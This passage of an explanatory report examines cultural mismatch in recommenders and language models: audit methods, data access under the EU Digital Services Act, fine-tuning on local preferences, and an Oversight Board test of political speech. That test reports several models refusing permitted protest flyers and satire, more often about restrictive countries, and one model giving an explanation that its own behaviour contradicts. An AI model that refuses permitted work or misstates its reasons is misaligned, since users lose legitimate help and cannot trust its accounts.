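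A follow-up, *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (2023), tested the measure on films, music and literature. It found that measures of accuracy, diversity, novelty and fairness miss something that commonality captures. Both papers suggest that a service may have to recommend some things to everyone regardless of their tastes.

The main objection is that somebody has to choose the categories. A public broadcaster has a mandate to do so, but a commercial platform does not, and a government might use the same idea to push the majority's culture on minorities. Calibration, however, can perpetuate the effects of earlier recommendations. A listener who has never heard local music because no service offered it would continue to get none. The two measures therefore assess different things, and an auditor should decide which one matters before looking at the data.

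### A procedure for finding a mismatch

The auditor first chooses the populations. These will usually be countries, divided further by language or region where the data allow.

The next step is to build a benchmark from what each population chooses, ideally over a recent period because tastes change. *Beyond Static Calibration* (2024) argues that comparing recommendations with a fixed history can give a wrong estimate of how well they fit. The auditor should also label items in at least two ways, such as by the artist's country of origin and the language of the lyrics, and report how many items have no label.

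Then the auditor samples impressions, the records of what the service put on people's screens. These are better than lists an algorithm produces in a laboratory, because later steps such as advertising or licensing rules may change the list. The auditor should record each item's position on the page, since people seldom scroll to the end, and should keep impressions from the home page separate from those in playlists and search results.

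The auditor then compares the share chosen with the share shown in each country and calculates a margin of error for the gap. This calculation should treat each user as a single observation, because even thousands of impressions from one person are evidence about only that person. Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across users. With 100 users, the margin of error for the average gap is about 6 points, and with 1,000 it is about 2. The 25-point gap in country A would exceed the margin of error in either sample, while the 5-point gap in country B would exceed it only in the larger one.

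### Finding the component responsible

NeuMF has no language model and still favoured American music, so an auditor who finds a cultural mismatch in a recommender that contains a language model can't assume that the language model caused it.

Measuring the local share at each stage helps locate where local tracks are lost. Suppose 36% of the candidates for listeners in country A are local, but only 16% of the top-ranked tracks are. Most of the loss then happens in ranking. The auditor can swap the language-model ranker for the older one and rerun the same requests. If the local share rises to 34%, the new ranker is responsible for most of the loss. If it stays near 16%, the cause is probably something the two rankers share, such as the listening records they were trained on.

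Some platforms can already swap embedding versions easily. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) describes a store that keeps each version separately, so a recommender can switch to a new version by changing its settings and switch back immediately. These embeddings represent images and video, but the same arrangement would work for text.

An auditor could copy an experiment at YouTube to separate the effect of a language model's pretraining from that of the platform's own data. He et al. trained four versions of their retrieval model. Two started from a pretrained Gemini model and two from random weights, and one of each pair had extra training on video descriptions and viewing histories. All four were then trained on the retrieval task. The table shows how well each predicted what people watched next, measured by recall in its top ten suggestions.

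| Starting point | Without extra training | With extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Pretrained Gemini | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Pretraining raised recall by 0.04 without the extra training but by only 0.01 with it. These figures don't show what would happen to a model's cultural leanings, which can persist even when pretraining adds little accuracy. The reward models that Christian and colleagues trained kept their leanings through tens of thousands of comparisons. An auditor would therefore measure the local share in each country instead of recall.

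Replaying old requests shows what a different system would have displayed, but not how people would have reacted. To measure reactions, the platform must randomly assign users to the two versions. Spotify did this when it added GLIDE's suggestions to its existing candidates, and GLIDE then supplied about 34% of the recommendations that users in the test group received. Running the same experiment in more countries and reporting results for each would test whether the language model changes the local share.

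### When past choices reflect past recommendations

The benchmark is the weakest part of the procedure because people can only click on what they see. Suppose listeners in country A would choose 40% local music from a fair selection. After years of being shown 15%, they might play only 20%. An auditor who compares 20% with 15% gets a divergence of 0.009, the same as in country B, instead of the 0.183 that comes from comparing 40% with 15%. The service's calibration therefore appears to improve as its recommendations pull users' habits away from what they would otherwise choose.

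The music studies all have this problem to some degree. Lesota and colleagues acknowledge that recommenders on other services had already influenced their Last.fm records. Deezer's data mix tracks that people sought out with tracks the service suggested. Matrosova and colleagues propose repeating the work with only the tracks people sought out. This would help, although people may search for a song because a recommender once played it to them.

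Platforms can reduce the problem by showing some items at random. Suppose a service fills a few slots with random tracks, half local and half foreign, and listeners play 6% of the local ones and 9% of the foreign ones. With equal exposure, local tracks get 6/(6 + 9) = 40% of plays. If the service drew the tracks from a catalogue that was 10% local, local tracks would get about 7% of plays, but dividing each group's plays by its exposure would return the local share to 40%. When Spotify trains GLIDE, it already gives extra weight to listening from randomised or exploratory slots, because earlier recommendations have less influence on that listening.

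Most random suggestions are poor, so platforms show few of them, and small countries then supply little data. Random suggestions also can't remove the effects of past exposure. Someone who has heard mainly American music for ten years may prefer it even when the choice is fair, and no experiment with clicks can show what they would have liked otherwise.

In surveys, people can say what they would like more of, including things the service never offers. But their answers may reflect the taste they wish they had, so surveys work best as a check on behavioural data. If listeners in country A say they want much more local music and also play it more often in randomly filled slots, that is fairly strong evidence of a mismatch.

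In data donation, volunteers give researchers copies of their records or install software that captures what a service shows them. The records can cover several services, so researchers could see whether people use a different one for local music. However, volunteers are rarely typical users, and a platform's export may list what a person played but not what the platform recommended.

### What outsiders can check

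Researchers can test a recommender without the platform's help by creating accounts. They might open two with identical listening histories, one registered in Finland and one in the United States, and record the recommendations each receives. This isolates the effect of the stated country better than comparing real users, who differ in many ways. But invented histories don't closely resemble real ones, and test accounts don't measure what Finnish users choose.

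Platforms' own data has become harder to access in some respects. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to give researchers access to data for studying systemic risks there. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) puts the number of designated platforms at about 25. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list in August 2026, classing ChatGPT as a search engine. Regulators are still explaining the rules to potential users. Slovenia's regulator, for example, scheduled an event for researchers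 on 2 December 2026 (Hunsky, 2026, *AKOS*).

In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) argues that neither the DSA nor the more detailed rules under it define "data", and that platforms interpret the word as aggregated, anonymised datasets that they have specified in advance. A calibration study, however, needs records of what individual users saw and chose. A table of total views by country could show how national averages differ, but not whether the people who wanted local music received it.

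Researchers would also have to argue that a cultural mismatch is a systemic risk. They could do so because the recognised risks include discrimination and harm to fundamental rights, but the argument is less direct than for illegal content. The law concerns risks in the EU, so it is doubtful that researchers could use it to get data about listeners in Brazil or India.

Platforms must publish their own risk assessments and outside audits each year. The documents are long and legalistic, so the news site Tech Policy Press has built a searchable library of them, which Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. Before asking a platform for data, a researcher could use the library to check whether the platform has considered cultural or linguistic minorities at all.

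Coverage is also a problem. YouTube belongs to a designated company, but Spotify and Deezer are not among the designated EU companies Peers lists, which are Booking.com, Zalando and two pornography sites. Outsiders studying music recommendations therefore depend mainly on test accounts, donated records and data that companies choose to release. Deezer published the data behind Matrosova and colleagues' study, but the owners of the Last.fm dataset that started this line of research took it down over licensing problems.

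## Trials of training on local data and local preferences

A developer who finds a cultural mismatch can try to remove it with more training, and the amount of local data this takes is evidence about the cause. If a few thousand local examples are enough, the model probably already had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it by default, since so few examples can't teach it much about a society. If the mismatch disappears only after training on a large amount of local text, the model probably lacked that knowledge.

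### Ratings from native speakers

The most direct local data are native speakers' judgements. *CARE* (Guo, Naous et al., 2025) collected them for 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, from social norms to proverbs. To find customs that locals rarely write down, native speakers who had studied abroad searched social media for accounts of culture shock. Nine models answered each question, and annotators rated how well each answer fitted local expectations on a scale from 1 to 10. The dataset has about 31,700 answers, but only nine people did most of the rating, compared with 3,603 for Community Alignment.

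Guo and colleagues then tuned four small models with DPO, using the best-rated and worst-rated answers to each question. They tested the models on 150 new questions per culture. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 10 against a human reference answer. The table shows average scores before and after tuning.

| Model | Chinese | Arab | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
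| Gemma2-9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Across all twelve combinations, the correlation between starting score and gain is only about 0.1, although the paper concludes that models with stronger initial scores gain more. Mistral fits that conclusion, since it was the weakest model and gained least, but Llama started almost as low in Chinese and had the largest gain in the table. A model may need some minimum of knowledge before preference tuning helps, but above that level the starting score predicts little.

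Some of the improvement also has little to do with culture. When Guo and colleagues tuned Llama on a general preference dataset translated into Arabic, its score on Arab culture rose to 3.88, about the same as with native judgements. In Chinese, the general data brought the score only to 4.16, so the native judgements clearly helped there.

The Japanese results best separate what a model has learned from what it writes by default, because other developers had already made versions of these models with extra pretraining and instruction tuning in Japanese. Llama scored 2.63 at first, 3.11 after tuning on native judgements alone, 5.69 after the Japanese training alone, and 6.01 after both. The Japanese training therefore helped several times as much as the native judgements did, which supports Takase and Honda's evidence that small models lacked local knowledge. However, most of the questions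 test knowledge of local customs, so a model might still have learned what a devout mourner would want to read and need only a little training to write it.

### Values from word associations

*ALIGN* (Liu, Manandhar Shrestha and Huang, 2026) comes closer to testing values. It used word associations, which psychologists collect by asking people for the first words that come to mind when they read a cue word. For "red", Americans offer "danger" or "stop", while Chinese people offer "happiness" or "luck". The associations came from native speakers in the United States and China and covered 10,000 to 12,000 cue words in each language. *ALIGN* trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B either to produce the associations (with SFT) or to rank them by how often people gave them (with PPO).

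After SFT, the share of Llama's top five associations that matched people's rose from 26% to 69% on Chinese cue words left out of the training. Qwen's share rose from 48% to the same level. The training data did not contain the answers for these cues, so the models must have drawn partly on what they already knew.

Liu and colleagues then asked the 50 World Values Survey questions on which Americans and Chinese differ most. After tuning, Qwen's answers matched Chinese values on 25 questions, up from 13 but still only half. The training data contained no survey questions, so training on the associations seems to have made Qwen more likely to default to a Chinese outlook it had already learned about. Alternatively, the associations themselves may carry values, as when Chinese speakers answer "country" with "wealthy and powerful".

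### A reward model for each country

Developers can also use local judgements to train a separate reward model for each country. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) did this for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, using the ratings in PRISM. To guard against extreme or mistaken judgements in a country's data, they compared each judgement with the scores of a "global" reward model trained on broad preference data.

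Their method has two steps. Filtering discards the pairs on which local people and the global model agree, which leaves between a third and a half of the data. Weighting then gives each remaining pair a weight of

min(1, exp((r(chosen) − r(rejected))/t)),

where r is the global model's score, "chosen" is the answer that the local person preferred, and t controls how quickly the weight falls. With t = 1, a pair counts 0.90 if the global model scores the rejected answer 0.1 higher, 0.37 if it scores it 1 higher, and only 0.05 if it scores it 3 higher. The more strongly the global model contradicts a judgement, the less that judgement affects training.

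The table gives the average accuracy of an older reward model from OpenAssistant at predicting which answer local people preferred. The global model's accuracy in the last column is zero by definition.

| Training | All local judgements | Judgements the global model contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0% |
| All local data, equal weights | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
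| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Both, with adjusted settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

A model trained with filtering alone learns mainly to reverse the global model's choices and does worse than chance overall. Weighting corrects this, but improves on ordinary training by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. With the newer Tülu 3 reward model, the best variant scored 63.0%, compared with 62.6% without local training.

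The weighting is also a flawed safeguard because it measures how strongly the global model disagrees with a local opinion, not how extreme that opinion is. If the global model strongly prefers secular condolences, the formula will treat an ordinary Mexican preference for a religious one as an outlier and nearly ignore it. This is a realistic danger, since Christian and colleagues' reward models had leanings of their own. Oh and colleagues accept that the global model is not necessarily right. They also warn that someone could use the same technique to tailor persuasion or misinformation to a region.

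### Training on survey answers

The simplest way to make a model match survey answers is to train it on them. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compared models from the United States, Poland and China with World Values Survey answers for 63 personas defined by country, sex, age group and education. No model fitted its home country best. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, did worse on Chinese personas than any model did on personas from any other country. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), which compared ten American and ten Chinese models on moral questions, also reports that American values persist in Chinese models.

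Czolgowski and Iyasele then trained models on the five personas they fitted worst. With fewer than 1,200 examples and under 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, they reduced the mismatch of the Polish model, Bielik, by 16.8%, and the fit improved for all five personas. That so little training was enough suggests that the model already had much of what it needed. But Bielik's worst-fitting personas changed from Americans to elderly Chinese people, and Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that training redistributed the bias instead of removing it. This change alone doesn't prove their conclusion, because when the five worst groups improve, others can become the worst even if nothing has changed for them.

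### Better matching with less variety

*Aligned but Flattened* tested whether training of this kind preserves the differences between people. It used six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and 31 survey questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and religion. For each of 14 countries, the researchers took 80 real survey respondents and told each model to answer as someone with the respondent's country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status. They trained the models by SFT on the answers of 20 other people per country. In a second version, they left out the Americans and Australians.

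The alignment score measures how closely the model's answer for a persona matches the real person's, with partial credit for a nearby point on a scale. The diversity score measures how much the model's answers differ between personas from different countries. Training raised every model's alignment score by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. The next table shows the effect on diversity, with ranges across the six models and both versions of the training.

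| Measure | People | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity score | 37.9 | 17.5–31.2 | 0.5–10.6 |
| Different answers given per question | 3.6 | 2.1–2.7 | 1.1–1.7 |
| Answers that match the most common human one | 50% | 39–42% | 46–58% |

After training, some models gave almost everyone the same answer, whatever their country, age or class. These models had learned one answer per question that was fairly close to most people's, instead of learning to match each of the 14 countries.

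Part of this trade-off comes from how alignment and diversity were measured. Suppose 60% of people in country A and 70% in country B would answer yes. The researchers recorded only each model's most probable answer, so a model whose probabilities matched both figures exactly would say yes for everyone. It would match 60% of people in A and 70% in B but have a diversity score of zero, although two people drawn from A and B disagree 46% of the time. If the model answered yes in the right proportions, its answers for A and B would also differ 46% of the time, but it would match fewer individuals, as with the 60–40 condolences earlier. The alignment score is therefore higher when answers are uniform. Even before any training, the models with less diversity had higher alignment, with a correlation of −0.91. Sampling many answers from the tuned models would show whether training removed the variety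 or left it in their probabilities.

That objection can't explain all of the results. A model that had learned the majority view would give the most common answer nearly every time, but the tuned models did so only about half the time. For example, 54% of people said they trust people of another nationality "somewhat", yet nearly all of the tuned models answered "do not trust very much" for every persona. Always answering "somewhat" would have scored higher on the study's measure. The researchers selected training examples for variety, so the training data may not have shown which answers were most common.

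The paper also reports harm to one group of Nigerians with whom the models were already poorly aligned. Qwen2.5's alignment with them fell from 51.5 to 37.6. With the full training set, however, three of the six models improved on this group. All six got worse only when the researchers left out the American and Australian data, and it is hard to explain that result as a majority crowding out a minority.

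The researchers tested only SFT. Preference tuning might behave differently, but there is little reason to expect better results, since GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis shows that tuning with a weak penalty also concentrates a model's answers.

### What a national target leaves out

Training a model on a country's typical answers assumes that such answers exist. Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, tested this assumption in India with a benchmark called Indica. They asked people in the north, south, east, west and centre the same 515 questions about everyday life. All five regions agreed on only 39.4% of them. On the other 312 or so, a model trained on a single "Indian" answer would be wrong for at least one region.

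Eight leading models correctly answered only 13% to 21% of Indica's region-specific questions. When a question named no region, they chose answers from the north and centre of India 30–40% more often than expected, and underrepresented the east and west. Country prompting can't correct this, because the models' representation of India is skewed towards particular regions. However, Indica tests customs, and regions with different customs could still share much the same values.

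In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore for the Re3Culture dataset. On a standard values questionnaire, the average difference between demographic groups within a country was 0.306, not far below the 0.354 between countries. All four countries are Asian, so the difference between countries might be larger in a more varied set.

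Participants also chose realistic situations that they considered important and distinctive in their culture, ranked the values that mattered in each, and wrote the response they thought right. When two values conflicted in a situation, a person's questionnaire answers correctly predicted which one they would rank higher only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Priorities also depended on the subject, with conformity ranked above independence in questions of law and rights but well below it in personal life choices. Training a model to reproduce a country's survey answers may therefore teach it little about how people there would want it to respond in a particular situation.

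Ordinary preference judgements have a different weakness, because training on them mostly teaches a model what a helpful answer looks like, even when the conversations are about values or controversial subjects. Yao and colleagues used a language model to sort the reasons that PRISM participants gave for preferring an answer in such conversations. Only 11.4% mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. People may not mention values that influenced them, so 11.4% is probably too low.

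Re3Culture also asked people to answer once for themselves and once for what they thought their community expected, and the two sets of answers differed. Models told to play people from these countries came closer to the perceived community expectations than to people's own values. They also matched adults under 45 better than older adults. Before collecting data, a developer has to decide whether "Japanese values" means what Japanese people want or what they think other Japanese people want.

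### A hard case: criticism of governments

Matching local values is harder to defend when local law punishes some opinions. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is a test by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms and is paid for by a trust that Meta funded. In March 2026 the Board asked ten models from six companies to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The requests were in English and came from Australia, where such criticism is legal.

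On average, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

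The Board says it cannot determine the cause, so these results do not establish that companies adapted their models to foreign censors. One reason to doubt that explanation is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, which protects free speech, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. Models may have learned from their training text that certain governments are a sensitive subject, or learned from safety training to avoid putting protesters in danger. When models answered that there was no good reason to join a protest in a restrictive country, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places. Deliberate restriction is also possible. For instance, both DeepSeek models always advised against protesting against Chinese authorities.

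The models' own explanations can't settle the question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a flyer about Turkey's president on the grounds that it didn't write them about "any political figure, regardless of country", but it wrote one about Donald Trump in all five attempts.

### Whether models should match local values

One response is that models should stay neutral. No developer has a mandate to steer another society's politics, and people who disagree can all use a model that doesn't take sides. The Board's results show that models can treat countries equally, since GPT-5.2 refused at almost the same rate for both groups of countries. The ten models together refused 41% of requests for opinions about leaders in each group.

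But treating groups equally doesn't determine how to treat them. A model that refused every flyer would be as even-handed as one that wrote them all. Many requests also have no neutral answer. For example, a condolence either mentions faith or leaves it out. Even in politics, *Clash of Languages* found that the neutral point shifts with the language of the prompt, and that languages with similar patterns don't group into Western, Islamic or Orthodox civilisations. A developer therefore couldn't correct for the shift with one adjustment per civilisation.

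Regulators may define neutrality more narrowly. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy against "ideologically motivated distortions" in answers to factual questions. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, describes that concern as speculative and the problem the Board found as real. A policy limited to factual questions might not cover the refusals, because a request for a flyer is not a factual question.

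The Oversight Board argues for a common minimum standard of rights. International human rights law strongly protects political speech, and under United Nations principles companies should try to honour those rights even where national laws conflict with them. One advantage of this approach is that its standard comes from treaties rather than from a company's annotators. Another is that it protects people whose own government or neighbours would silence them. The Board wants companies to disclose government requests that affect their models and to tell users when a law has influenced an answer. Its commentary *An Export We Don’t Want* also calls for continuous oversight by independent experts.

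Governments that punish criticism evidently reject this reading of the law. It is also debatable whether a right to speak includes a right to a chatbot's help with the writing. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a model shouldn't help critics of one government and refuse critics of another merely because the second government punishes them. But a minimum set of rights gives no guidance on most everyday requests, such as the choice between the two condolences.

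One argument for reflecting the population is that when a model knows nothing about the user, the local majority's preferred reply pleases the most people. Yao and colleagues add that some questions, such as how to refuse a request from an elderly relative, depend on other people's expectations as well as the user's own preferences.

The flyers show the limits of this argument. It isn't clear whether a model should reflect opinion in Australia, where the user is, or in Thailand, which the flyers are about. Also, people who could go to prison for criticising a king may not tell a survey interviewer what they think of him. A model trained to match their recorded answers could reproduce the effects of the law even if nobody asked for censorship.

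Serving the individual avoids that problem, because the model helps the person who asked. It also best fits the evidence on variation, since most of the differences Wightman and colleagues measured were within countries. Even a perfect national default would therefore suit many people badly. A user in Bangkok might want to know that the flyer could lead to prosecution, and a warning, unlike a refusal, would let them decide for themselves.

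This approach needs information that users often don't give, and collecting it costs money and reduces their privacy. A model that adopts each user's values could also strengthen their prejudices or write propaganda for whoever asks, so it needs a limit, something like the floor of rights. These problems are small for a message such as "I'm struggling with a loss". The model can ask whether faith is a comfort, or follow a hint in the user's words, and use the local majority's preference only when it has neither an answer nor a hint.
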